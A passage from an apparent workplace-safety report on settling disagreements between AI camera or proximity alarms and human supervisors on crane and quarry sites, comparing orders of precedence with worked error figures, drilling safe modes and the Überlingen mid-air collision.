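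HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives the same factor of up to 10 for basic alarm functions that depend on an operator's response. These figures are conventions for estimating risk, not measured failure rates. They come from process plants, where an operator may have a control room and a written response for each alarm. A supervisor on a noisy building site could well do worse.

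In 2024, DNV thought AI was unlikely to enter dedicated safety functions soon. The main obstacle was the burden of proof that the safety standards impose, which more capable models won't remove by themselves. DNV did expect AI to spread through advisory and control systems, where the requirements are looser. A site's AI camera or proximity stop may therefore be less rigorously developed than the conventional safeguards around it, and the employer shouldn't assume that an alarm, or the absence of an alarm, is as reliable.

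### Reaching a safe state before a person takes over

A person with full authority to take control may not be ready to do so. Someone who has watched an automated system for hours may have only a vague idea of what it is doing. Havtil's *Automation and autonomous systems* therefore treats clear information about the system's status, and support for switching from automatic to manual control, as important for safety.

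Automated drilling has a method for this handover, called Safe Mode Management. D-WIS's *Drilling Process Protection*, from a project to standardise how drilling software connects to rigs, describes how it works:

1. An automated function fails, or the rig's control system loses its connection to an outside application.
2. The control system brings the drilling machines into a safe state, which depends on what the rig is doing at the time.
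3. It holds that state for at least a few tens of seconds, while the driller works out what has happened.
4. The driller takes manual control.

Rodica Mihai, a researcher at the Norwegian institute NORCE, told Havtil that the temporary safe state replaces two worse options, shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. The control system has to act first because people can be too slow. *Drilling Systems Automation* notes that some drilling events happen so fast that the response must be built into the control system.

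Stopping a machine doesn't always make it safe. Markussen and colleagues give the example of the systems that hold a floating rig in position, which would be dangerous to shut down completely. The crane has a milder version of this problem, because stopping it may leave the load hanging over the walkway. Before connecting the camera system to the hoist, the contractor would have to decide what the crane should do at each stage of a lift. For example, it could hold the load still over closed ground but move it slowly clear if it is over people.

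Safe Mode Management only partly fits a disagreement between a supervisor and an AI system, because a failure triggers it. If the camera system wrongly reports an empty walkway, all its parts may be working normally, so safe mode would not start. Mihai raises the related problem of automatically detecting when systems using different data have assessed the same situation differently. A site could treat an unresolved conflict between the camera and a spotter as a trigger for safe mode. The crane would go to its safe state, and then someone would decide whether to release the lift.

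### Whether a person must always be able to take control

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, call human control of safety-critical systems an important goal as automation and AI spread. Such control is useful in practice because no designer can foresee every situation. If loose rock starts to fall towards a truck that has stopped because of dust, the driver needs to be able to move. European law also supports human control where it requires that overseers be able to disregard an AI system's output.

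Some safeguards exist because people under pressure would cancel them. A supervisor with a late delivery and a waiting crew is badly placed to judge whether a particular alarm matters. Ringstad and colleagues criticise approaches to AI risk that rely too heavily on people as the last barrier and assume that human oversight is feasible.

Drilling systems already restrict human control. D-WIS describes safe operating envelopes, which limit the commands that machines will accept from drillers as well as from software. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021) explains that pulling the drill string upwards lowers the pressure in the well, and that the hole can become unstable if the pressure drops too far. The system therefore continuously calculates a maximum speed and substitutes its own value for any command that exceeds it. The driller is still the fallback if automatic recovery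 fails.

A limit that nobody on site can cancel is easiest to justify when the safeguard is seldom wrong and the machine is safe when it stops. Limits based on weight or pressure often meet both conditions. Cameras detect people less reliably, so a driver or operator will sometimes need to override a camera-based safeguard, for example to move at walking pace while a spotter watches. Allowing this means the safeguard can stay on during normal operation. None of this justifies restricting a person's ability to stop the machine.

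### A truck that keeps stopping for dust

A proximity system on a quarry truck keeps detecting dust as an obstacle, and the driver restarts the truck each time. By mid-morning the supervisor, who is behind on deliveries, wants to switch the system off until the dust clears.

Even if every stop so far has been needless, dust that confuses the sensor also makes it harder for the driver to see someone on foot, so the supervisor would be switching off the safeguard when the driver most needs it. Spraying the road with water would keep the dust down. If that doesn't work and the trucks have to keep running, a manager could approve a bypass until the end of the shift, provided nobody is on foot in the area and the trucks keep to a low speed limit. If the site can't keep people out, the driver should park the truck.

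Leaving the system on and restarting the truck 30 times isn't much better than switching the system off, because by then the driver may be pressing the button without looking. The employer could set a limit, say three false stops in an hour, after which the driver parks the truck and reports a fault. Without a limit, repeatedly cancelling stops can become a bypass that nobody has approved.

### A supervisor who makes the camera less sensitive

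The crane's camera system sounds so many false alarms that the operator has stopped looking up. The supervisor lowers the system's sensitivity. The site becomes quieter, and the supervisor may reasonably believe it is also safer, since the crew might now respond to the remaining alarms.

Suppose the system had been producing 200 alarms a week, 20 of them for people in real danger. After the change it produces 60, 17 of them for people in real danger. The supervisor will notice 140 fewer interruptions but has no easy way to discover that three of the missing alarms were correct. The night-shift supervisor may not know that the setting has changed, and may take the silence to mean the walkway is clear.

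The contractor should therefore treat a new threshold as a change to the safeguard. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, recommends configuration management, which means controlling and tracking changes to a system throughout its life. It also advises against using AI in environments and contexts where nobody has validated it. Using a camera at a new setting without testing it there arguably goes against that advice.

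Before approving the change, the contractor could run the old and new settings on the same recorded footage and have someone count the people each setting misses. It might find a narrower fix, such as moving the camera or clearing the jackets off the railing. If it changes the threshold, it should record both values, tell every shift and set a date to review the decision. A safety officer, who already sets the size of the danger zone under Hong Kong's crane rules, could approve the change.

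Thresholds can also change without anyone on site deciding to change them, for example when a supplier updates the software. The contractor should ask the supplier to give notice of updates, and repeat the comparison after each one before relying on the alarm again.

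## Four orders of precedence compared

Even at its approved setting, a camera system will sometimes sound an alarm the supervisor thinks is false, and sometimes stay silent when the supervisor sees danger. An order of precedence has to cover both situations. If work stops when both the AI and the supervisor see danger, and continues when neither does, there are four possible rules.

| Order of precedence | AI reports danger, supervisor sees none | Supervisor sees danger, AI is silent |
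|---|---|---|
| The supervisor has the last word | Continue | Stop |
| The AI has the last word | Stop | Continue |
| Either can stop the work | Stop | Stop |
| Both must agree before the work stops | Continue | Continue |

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) define the same four rules mathematically, mostly with a doctor and a diagnostic system in mind.

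### The supervisor has the last word

The practical argument for this rule is that supervisors often have information that never reaches the software, such as a rigger's radio call about a frayed sling. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) make a second argument in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They argue that people are always responsible for what an automated system does, so people must be able to take full control of it. "Defer to people" is one of fourteen design principles they drew from a review of 120 articles. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to override it, in two crashes that killed 346 people.

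The principle also requires that automation not sway people's judgement too much, since an override is of little use to someone who has stopped thinking for themselves. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how assertive they are, from neutral information through recommendations to a hard stop or takeover, and advise designers to be conservative. They acknowledge that the principles still need testing in practice.

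Others defend human authority in more general terms. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that people must keep final authority over choices that affect life safety, and that an AI system should have full autonomy only in low-risk, routine work. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which is about AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, holds that however well the system performs, a patient or clinician must be able to stop its output from taking effect until a professional has reviewed it.

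These arguments support human control in general better than they support giving the supervisor the final decision. The contractor is also responsible for the lift, and could reasonably decide that a supervisor who is behind schedule shouldn't dismiss alarms on their own. A crane can usually pause, whereas the 737 MAX pilots couldn't pause in mid-air while fighting a system that was steering them towards the ground.

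The effect of the medical test also depends on the AI's output. Blocking the camera system's output keeps the load on the ground if that output clears the lift, but sends the load over the walkway if it is a stop. A supervisor with the last word on both has as much power to start a dangerous lift as to prevent one.

### The AI has the last word

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the track-record argument for deferring to a more reliable machine. If you know that an AI system is right more often than you are about some question, but you weigh its answer against your own evidence and sometimes override it, you will probably replace more right answers than wrong ones. You would therefore do best to adopt its answer and set your own reasons aside. Lange adds that some AI systems don't get tired or face the social and economic pressures that human experts do. On a building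 site, for example, a waiting concrete lorry would not affect a camera system's assessment.

Lange rejects this view. A reliable system can still lack a fact that the user has, and its good record may lead the user to assume that it has already taken the fact into account. Human experts often hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their expertise, but an AI system may give no such sign. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a user who has dropped their own reasons has no basis for judging it.

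He proposes instead that people defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable, but withhold deference in four circumstances:

- The question is outside the area in which somebody has validated the system, for example when a camera tested in daylight is working at dusk.
- The system has shown a bias or a recurring error, such as mistaking jackets for people.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees, such as a spotter with a clear view of the walkway.
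- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as the call about the sling.

The crane examples are additions to Lange's list. He thinks few current AI systems would qualify for default deference. A rule that included all four exceptions would also return many decisions to the supervisor, who would have to judge whether an exception applied.

Another problem with the track-record argument on a worksite is that "more reliable" can mean different things. Campagner and colleagues distinguish an AI that is more accurate overall from one that is better both at detecting a condition and at ruling it out. A camera system that finds more people than the supervisor but also raises more false alarms is better only at detection.

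The other problem is that an order of precedence governs what people do, and the argument only addresses what they should believe. A supervisor can reasonably believe that an alarm is false and still hold the lift, because a short delay is far less serious than a death.

If the AI always had the last word, a supervisor who saw somebody under the hook could not stop the lift unless the AI also reported danger. Few employers would want that, and on an American site the crane operator could refuse the load anyway. Aviation has a machine-first rule for collision warnings, discussed in the next section, but it covers a narrow emergency in which the system tells pilots what to do. For most worksites, the sensible version would give the AI the last word only when it reports danger. The supervisor could still stop a lift when the AI reports none, so either one could stop the work.

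### Voting in safety engineering

Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for process plants face a similar choice when they install two sensors. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can shut the plant down, while a two-out-of-two arrangement shuts it down only if both detect a problem. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), an engineering explainer, gives illustrative figures, which this section converts to percentages and ratios.

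| Arrangement | Chance of failing to shut down when needed | Spurious shutdowns compared with one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | Same |
| One out of two | 0.14% | Twice as many |
| Two out of two | 6.6% | About 1 for every 1,550 |
| Two out of three | 0.43% | About 1 for every 500 |

With one-out-of-two voting, the plant misses a necessary shutdown only if both sensors have failed, but a fault in either can cause a spurious one. With two-out-of-two voting, a fault in either sensor can cause the plant to miss a necessary shutdown, but a spurious one requires faults in both. "Either can stop" corresponds to one out of two, and "both must agree" to two out of two.

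The case for requiring the AI system and the supervisor to agree before work stops is stronger when the danger is mild and a stop is costly. The same requirement sounds reckless when somebody might be under a load. Kenexis notes that engineers use two-out-of-two voting to avoid spurious shutdowns where the safety requirement is low. A site might reasonably apply the same rule to a camera that checks for gloves.

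Needless stops can also make a plant less safe. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, explains that frequent spurious shutdowns make operators trust the safeguard less, so operators may bypass it, and that every restart is another chance for human error. The process-safety standard IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious shutdowns. An employer could set a similar limit for an AI alarm.

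The benefit of a second sensor depends heavily on whether the two fail for different reasons. Ye's formulas include a "beta factor", the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. Kenexis's figures match these formulas with that share set to zero. If the share were 5%, the one-out-of-two arrangement would fail about 0.3% of the time instead of 0.14%. A camera and a supervisor can also fail together, for example in fog or when a stack of formwork blocks both views.

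### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A site carries out 10,000 lifts, of which 100 are hazardous. The AI detects 90% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe lifts. The supervisor, judging alone, detects 80% of the hazards and would needlessly stop 2% of the safe lifts. Their errors are independent, so the supervisor is just as likely to notice a hazard the AI misses as one it detects.

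"Either can stop" misses a hazard only when both the AI system and the supervisor miss it, which happens in 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 lifts. It causes a needless stop whenever at least one of them sees danger in a safe lift, which happens in 9,900 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98), or about 683, lifts. "Both must agree" misses 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 28 hazards and causes 9,900 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 10, needless stops.

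| Order of precedence | Missed hazards | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 20 | 198 |
| AI alone | 10 | 495 |
| Either can stop | 2 | 683 |
| Both must agree | 28 | 10 |

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to choose between these rules. Campagner and colleagues define "synergy" as a person and an AI system being right more often together than either is alone, and they note that requiring agreement may beat relying on the person alone when the condition is rare. The "both must agree" rule achieves synergy here because it produces 38 errors, against 218 for the supervisor and 505 for the AI, but it also misses more hazards than either would alone. Hazards are so rare that a supervisor who never stopped a lift would make only 100 errors, fewer than the supervisor in the example.

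The employer has to decide how many needless stops it would accept to avoid one missed hazard. Compared with the supervisor alone, "either can stop" prevents 18 missed hazards and adds 485 needless stops, or about 27 for each hazard. It is therefore the better of the two if the employer would accept more than that. If each needless stop wastes ten minutes, 27 of them waste four and a half hours. Most missed hazards hurt nobody, but that delay still seems reasonable to avoid lifting a load over somebody.

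Of the four rules, "both must agree" is best if a missed hazard is less than about 24 times as bad as a needless stop, and "either can stop" is best if it is more than 27 times as bad. The supervisor alone is best only in the narrow range between them, and the AI alone is never best. Different error rates would change these results, so an employer can't copy them.

#### A supervisor who cancels the AI's stops

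On 503 lifts in the example, the AI reports danger that the supervisor doesn't see, and only 18 of those lifts are hazardous. A supervisor who dismisses all 503 alarms will be right 96% of the time, which may feel like good judgement, but will miss all 18 hazards.

Suppose that either can stop the work, but the supervisor can cancel a stop that only the AI has called for. The supervisor cancels half of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. That adds 9 missed hazards to the 2 that both miss, for a total of 11. About 49 of the 485 false stops remain, bringing the total number of needless stops to about 247. The other 437 still interrupt work, but only briefly if the supervisor checks quickly.

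Letting the supervisor cancel the AI's stops is a large improvement on the supervisor alone, with 9 fewer missed hazards for about 49 more full stops. But compared with letting every AI stop stand, it results in 9 more missed hazards and 437 fewer full stops. Leaving aside the short pauses, the employer should allow cancellation only if a missed hazard does less harm than about 49 needless stops, or if the supervisor can get better at telling true alarms from false ones.

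#### When the errors are not independent

If the supervisor catches only 40% of the hazards that the AI misses, "either can stop" leaves 6 hazards undetected instead of 2. The supervisor still detects 80% of all hazards, but more of those are hazards the AI also detects. "Either can stop" now catches only 14 more hazards than the supervisor alone, so it is the better rule only if a missed hazard is worse than about 35 needless stops.

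Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealised assumption, since it requires that neither party see the other's output before judging. A supervisor on the crane site hears the alarm and notices when it is quiet. A later section describes evidence that people in this position tend to repeat the machine's mistakes. In the seven clinical case studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, a person and an AI could do better together despite such biases, as long as their errors were different enough.

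If the contractor adds a spotter as reliable as the supervisor and stops the lift whenever two of the three see danger, the site would miss about 7 hazards and stop needlessly about 23 times. That is a good result for one extra person, but it assumes that the three make mistakes independently. A spotter standing next to the supervisor would probably add much less than one on the far side of the formwork.

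### What a site would have to measure

To replace the invented figures with its own, a site would need to know:

- how many lifts are hazardous;
- how often the AI detects hazards and raises false alarms on that site, at its current setting;
- how often the supervisor does the same without hearing the alarm;
- what share of the AI's misses the supervisor catches;
- how often supervisors cancel true and false stops;
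- what a missed hazard costs compared with a full stop and a short pause.

The alarm log records only the number of alarms and perhaps the cancellations. To find hazards that the AI missed, somebody has to review footage of lifts during which no alarm sounded, preferably from a different camera. To measure the supervisor's unaided judgement, the contractor could silence the alarm during staged tests with dummies and ask the supervisor to record what they see.

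The share of AI misses that the supervisor catches will be the hardest to measure. In the example, the AI misses only 10 hazards in 10,000 lifts. At 60 lifts a day, the site would need more than five months to collect those 10 cases. The supervisor would catch 8 of them if the errors were independent and 4 under the pessimistic assumption, so the site would have to tell the two apart from a difference of only four cases. A contractor with several similar sites could pool their results. Until it has good data, it should assume that the supervisor and the AI miss many of the same hazards.

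*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes an alternative to a fixed order of precedence. The AI's authority is a weight between 0 and 1 that changes as evidence about the AI's reliability comes in. The final decision blends the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process. In Dixon's simulations, this policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule did better when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon also tested the policy on historical market data.

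An investor can split money 70:30 between two recommendations, but a crane must either stop or keep going. A crew would also struggle to follow a rule that changed from one lift to the next. The contractor could still review its order of precedence every few months using the same kind of evidence. Dixon's advice to rely mainly on outside validation rather than the AI's stated confidence would apply to that review too.

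### Separate rules for stopping and releasing

The four rules treat a disagreement as a single decision, but on most lifts it can involve a stop decision and a release decision. People often have to make the stop decision within seconds, without knowing who is right. Once the load is safely still, they usually have time to look behind the formwork before making the release decision.

The "either can stop" rule suits the decision to pause, because it misses the fewest hazards and a pause usually causes little disruption. In the example, it would pause about 8% of lifts, or nearly five a day on a site with 60 lifts. If the AI's false alarm rate were 20% instead of 5%, there would be about 13 pauses a day, and the contractor would do better to fix the camera system before relying on the rule.

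For the release decision, the quality of the check matters more than who has the last word. The supervisor in the example cancels half of the true stops, perhaps after a glance across the site. If walking over to look reduced that to one in ten, the site would miss about 4 hazards instead of 11, with the same 247 full stops. The employer can therefore let the supervisor release the lift but require a closer look first.

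American offshore rules already assign these decisions to different people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, everyone on an offshore facility must have the authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger doesn't exist or has passed. The decision must be recorded in writing, and everyone must know who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else.

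The same separation appears in machine design. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) requires a machine's stop control to have priority over its start controls. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit it to be restarted. An employer could treat the end of an AI alarm the same way, so that a green camera display permits somebody to release the lift but doesn't release it automatically.

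Neither set of rules was written for disagreements with AI, and the offshore rule would be too slow to apply to every camera alarm, because a building site's most senior manager can't come out to approve nearly five crane lifts a day. If only the AI raised the alarm, the supervisor could release the lift by making a specified check. If a person called the stop, releasing the lift could require that person's agreement or a decision from somebody more senior. A supervisor who can't see the danger zone shouldn't be able to release a lift without asking someone who can.

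Some machines don't need a person to release them each time. The European Union's regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if doing so doesn't create a hazard. A warehouse forklift that slows for a pedestrian and moves off when the aisle is clear might meet that condition, but a crane with a blind spot over a walkway probably wouldn't.

### Stops that are themselves dangerous

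The case for "either can stop" depends on stopping being safe. In the example, if more than about 1 in 27 needless stops created a danger as serious as a missed hazard, the extra stops would cancel out the rule's advantage over the supervisor alone.

A crane can pause with a load suspended, but the crew can't leave the load hanging while they argue. OSHA forbids operators to leave the controls while a load is suspended, except under strict conditions, including barriers or caution lines that keep all employees out of the area where the load could fall. If nobody can resolve the disagreement quickly, the operator should set the load down on clear ground. The contractor can choose suitable places to set it down before the lift begins.

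Builders can pause a half-finished concrete pour for longer, but not indefinitely. Suppose a sensor reports that a prop under the formwork is moving, and the supervisor thinks the sensor is faulty. Carrying on adds weight to a structure that may be failing. Stopping may leave the formwork unevenly loaded, and the concrete already in place will start to set, which can leave a weak joint. The pour should still stop at first, with everyone out from underneath, because the builders can repair a weak joint but not undo a collapse. But someone competent to judge the props has to arrive before the concrete sets, so the contractor should arrange in advance for that person to be less than two hours away.

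The European machinery rules address the same problem. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and a machine doesn't need one if it wouldn't reduce the risk. Stopping must not make the machine drop anything it is holding. An employer can apply this idea by defining a stop as a move to the safe state agreed for that stage of the work. Anyone, including the AI, can then call for a stop without knowing what that state is.

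### Disagreements over the remedy

When the camera system signals a stop but the supervisor wants to move the load clear of a person underneath, the "either can stop" rule doesn't make clear what to do. Holding the load leaves it above the person, while moving it could carry it over somebody else or start it swinging.

The offshore rule suggests letting anyone demand that the work stop, while the person in charge decides how to stop it safely. On the crane site, the supervisor could choose among the safe states the contractor has approved for that stage of the lift. The camera system has no information about whether the ground beyond the walkway is clear, so its alarm should prompt the supervisor to choose a safe state but should not select one itself. An American operator would still have to obey a stop signal from anyone, and the supervisor could then let the load move once the way was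 clear. In either case, somebody should also shout to the person underneath, who can probably get out of the way faster than the crane can.

People have more time to settle disagreements over written procedures. If an AI-drafted plan requires a barrier and the supervisor wants a second signaller, the crew can have both. If the plan sends the load over the road and the supervisor prefers the walkway, the crew can use only one route, and neither is obviously more cautious. The lift should wait until a person competent to plan it has compared how many people use each route, whether the site can close either one, and what the crane can safely carry at the distance each requires.

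## What happens when no order of precedence is written down

In its July 2026 fact sheet, Safe Work Australia gives the example of a flawed patient care plan created by software that workers have little authority to override. It also warns that workers may have to answer to their employer, or even in law, for AI decisions they can't control or explain. Other people may also be able to influence the output. On the crane site, a night-shift supervisor might have to answer for an alarm that failed to sound because the day shift had changed its threshold.

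Some employers will feel they have dealt with this by describing AI as advisory. Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety* quotes the two organisations' recommendation that AI be a tool for "decision support, rather than decision authority". A site could adopt that sentence and still have no order of precedence, because it leaves at least four questions open:

- Who may release work that the AI has stopped? After an alarm, the operator may wait for the supervisor's word while the supervisor assumes that the operator will carry on once the display turns green.
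- May a junior worker rely on the AI against the supervisor? A labourer who has seen nothing and has only heard the alarm may doubt that this is enough to use stop-work authority.
- Who decides when the supervisor is away? The most experienced person left at lunchtime may be a rigger who has never learned which parts of the walkway the camera covers.
- Whose rule applies when the crane hire company and the main contractor have given different instructions? A delivery driver may know neither.

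For some machines, such as cranes in the United States, the law partly settles who prevails. Otherwise, people on site decide as disagreements come up, often in a hurry. Two people can also decide differently without either realising it, as two aircraft crews did in 2002.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard both planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the final minute from cockpit recordings, radar data and the memory of a computer found in the wreckage.

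The aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and he noticed the conflict too late. His colleague was resting, and technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a reduced mode. He was also guiding a delayed flight towards another airport from a second workstation.

Both aircraft also carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of controllers. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At that height, it warns pilots of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest point. At about 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken and visual command to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

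| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew obeys | TCAS: "climb"; the crew has just begun to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports the TCAS descent; the controller doesn't hear it | |
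| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keeps descending |

When TCAS first commanded a climb, the Tupolev's copilot pointed it out. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" He pointed out the command again when TCAS repeated it, but nobody took it up. He was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official function on that flight, so his position was much like that of a labourer who trusts an alarm the supervisor has dismissed.

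The captain had reasons to follow the controller, who spoke first, sounded urgent, mentioned the other aircraft and then repeated the instruction. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't already told them to descend. If that is right, the controller's instruction prevailed because it came first. The same thing could easily happen on a building site when the alarm sounds just after the supervisor has waved the load on.

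The controller didn't know that TCAS had contradicted him, because the system sent no automatic message to the ground. International procedures required controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. But the Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls and the radio frequency was busy, so the report came 23 seconds after the advisory. By then the controller had turned to the other flight. Any order of precedence that depends on a report can fail this way. For example, the operator may hear the camera alarm in the cab while the supervisor, on the far side of the load, doesn't.

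### Contradictory instructions on paper

The pilots had plenty of written guidance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but put the warning in an annex of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures left captains free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, and also required pilots to follow its advisories except in an emergency.

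The Tupolev's operations manual had a similar contradiction. One passage described looking out of the window and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. A leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities advised pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instructions, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft.

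The BFU found that the rules were incomplete, inconsistent and partly contradictory, and counted this among the systemic causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich. The immediate causes it named were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory.

The Tupolev's manual already prohibited what its crew did, so having a correct rule in a manual isn't enough. The crew had completed a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised in one, but their exercises didn't include a controller contradicting TCAS.

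Officials disagreed about the rule even after the crash. DW reported that European officials thought pilots had to follow the onboard system, TCAS, and ignore conflicting advice from controllers, while Russian officials expected pilots to consider both before deciding. Albright (2012) holds in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules clearly favoured TCAS and that ICAO's didn't cover such conflicts. BFU's quotations suggest that ICAO's rules did cover them, but confusingly. That may be worse, because each reader could find a passage that supported their own view.

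There had also been warnings. Albright describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, with 677 people on the two aircraft, in which a trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, a safety bulletin from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, begins with another case in which a controller's instruction contradicted an advisory. Law urged all crews to follow the advisories, but the collision happened while he was still preparing the bulletin. A building site may get similar warnings, for example when an operator stops a lift because of an alarm and annoys a supervisor who had expected it to continue. People may remember only the argument if nobody was hurt.

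### Why pilots follow the system

BFU concluded that the only suitable procedure for TCAS is for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and then tell the controller. Eurocontrol agreed. It holds that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

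Pilots should begin the manoeuvre given by TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, within five seconds, and talking to the controller could use up the time they need to avoid the other aircraft. They are also unlikely to have better information than TCAS provides. At Überlingen the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots in the dark, too fast for either crew to judge the distance by eye until the last few seconds. The BFU, the German agency that investigated the collision, accepts in principle that the pilot should make the final decision, but points out that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS.

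Coordination is probably the strongest reason. A command to descend is safe only if the other crew doesn't descend too. BFU found that the Boeing's pilots reacted correctly, and they died because the other crew also descended. TCAS can reverse its commands when a crew goes the wrong way, but only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending almost level with each other.

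TCAS also has a narrow task. It uses the positions and altitudes of aircraft with working transponders and gives only vertical commands. It doesn't have to recognise a person behind a stack of formwork or tell whether a load is in the air.

Most workplace AI differs on all of these points. A crane can usually pause. The supervisor may know about the frayed sling, which the camera can't detect. The alarm warns of a danger without giving a remedy, and it isn't coordinated with instructions to anyone else. Überlingen therefore gives little support to a general rule that workers should obey the machine.

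Suppose two tower cranes have overlapping jibs, and a shared system signals one operator to hold still and the other to swing away. A supervisor who radios either operator with a different instruction could cause a collision. An employer could reasonably give such a system precedence over the supervisor, provided that each signal is safe to follow whatever the crane is carrying.

More generally, everyone should follow the same rule. The collision that night would probably also have been avoided if both crews had followed the controller. The controller gave the Boeing no new instruction, so if its crew had ignored TCAS they would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them, at the collision altitude of 34,890 feet. A controller-first rule would be worse in general, because TCAS issues an advisory only when normal separation has already broken down.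 Even so, an operator who stops at every alarm and a supervisor who expects the lift to continue may be less safe together than two people who share an imperfect rule.

German guidance in force at the time also let pilots who could see the other aircraft decide that no manoeuvre was necessary, but it forbade them ever to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. A crane site could adopt a similar limit. Once the alarm has sounded, the supervisor and operator may disagree about whether to set the load down elsewhere or hold it where it is, but nobody may lower it towards the walkway until someone has looked.

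### How an unwritten rule develops

Even without a written rule, people learn whose judgement usually prevails and what they risk by disagreeing. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about AI systems they used at work: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work an AI system scheduled or steered. The researchers identified three roles for AI, which depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it. The crane examples in this table are hypothetical.

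| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker answers for | On the crane site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Their own decision | The supervisor treats an alarm as a reason to look |
| Arbiter | The AI | A decision they didn't make | Software cancels a lift, and the supervisor explains the delay to the client |
| Manager | The worker, but the AI's output is the default | Any departure from that default | The supervisor has to defend every dismissed alarm at a weekly meeting |

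A recruiting director described the third role, in which the AI's recommendation becomes the starting point. The director can still reject it, so the AI doesn't formally have the last word, but people who disagree have to explain themselves to the team, which takes more effort than agreeing. Choosing something else, the director said, "feels like the decision that needs defending".

A project manager's questions could also establish an order of precedence on a building site without the manager meaning to. Supervisors will probably start to obey the camera system if the manager asks only about dismissed alarms, and they will learn to dismiss it if the questions are always about lost crane time.

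An unwritten rule can also change from week to week. One worker at a chain business said that someone would come to check whether staff were following the AI's schedule. Staff followed it for a while after each visit, then went back to what they preferred. If supervisors treat alarms the same way, whether they obey one will depend on how recently the safety manager visited.

The bank employees had the least control over the decisions they had to explain. Software approved or refused loans, and customers asked the employees why. Two branch managers thought the software had missed the context when a bankruptcy followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They had few ways to add that context or change the result. A supervisor who knows about a frayed sling would be in a similar position if the software's only options were "accept" and "reject".

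Workers sometimes ignore an AI system without having a better reason. A supply-chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored its output disrupted the work of everyone who depended on it. The colleagues could see only their own tasks, so the instruction may have looked pointless to them. The coordination problem at Überlingen was similar, but the stakes were higher.

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for arrangements in which workers answer for outcomes even though some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. They found that employers often installed a system for productivity or coordination, and the worker's role became clear only afterwards. The study is too small to show how common this is, and none of the participants ran a worksite. Each role also matched one group of workers. All the doctors described an assistant and all the bank staff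 described an arbiter, so some of the differences may come from the type of work.

### Blame for following and for rejecting an AI output

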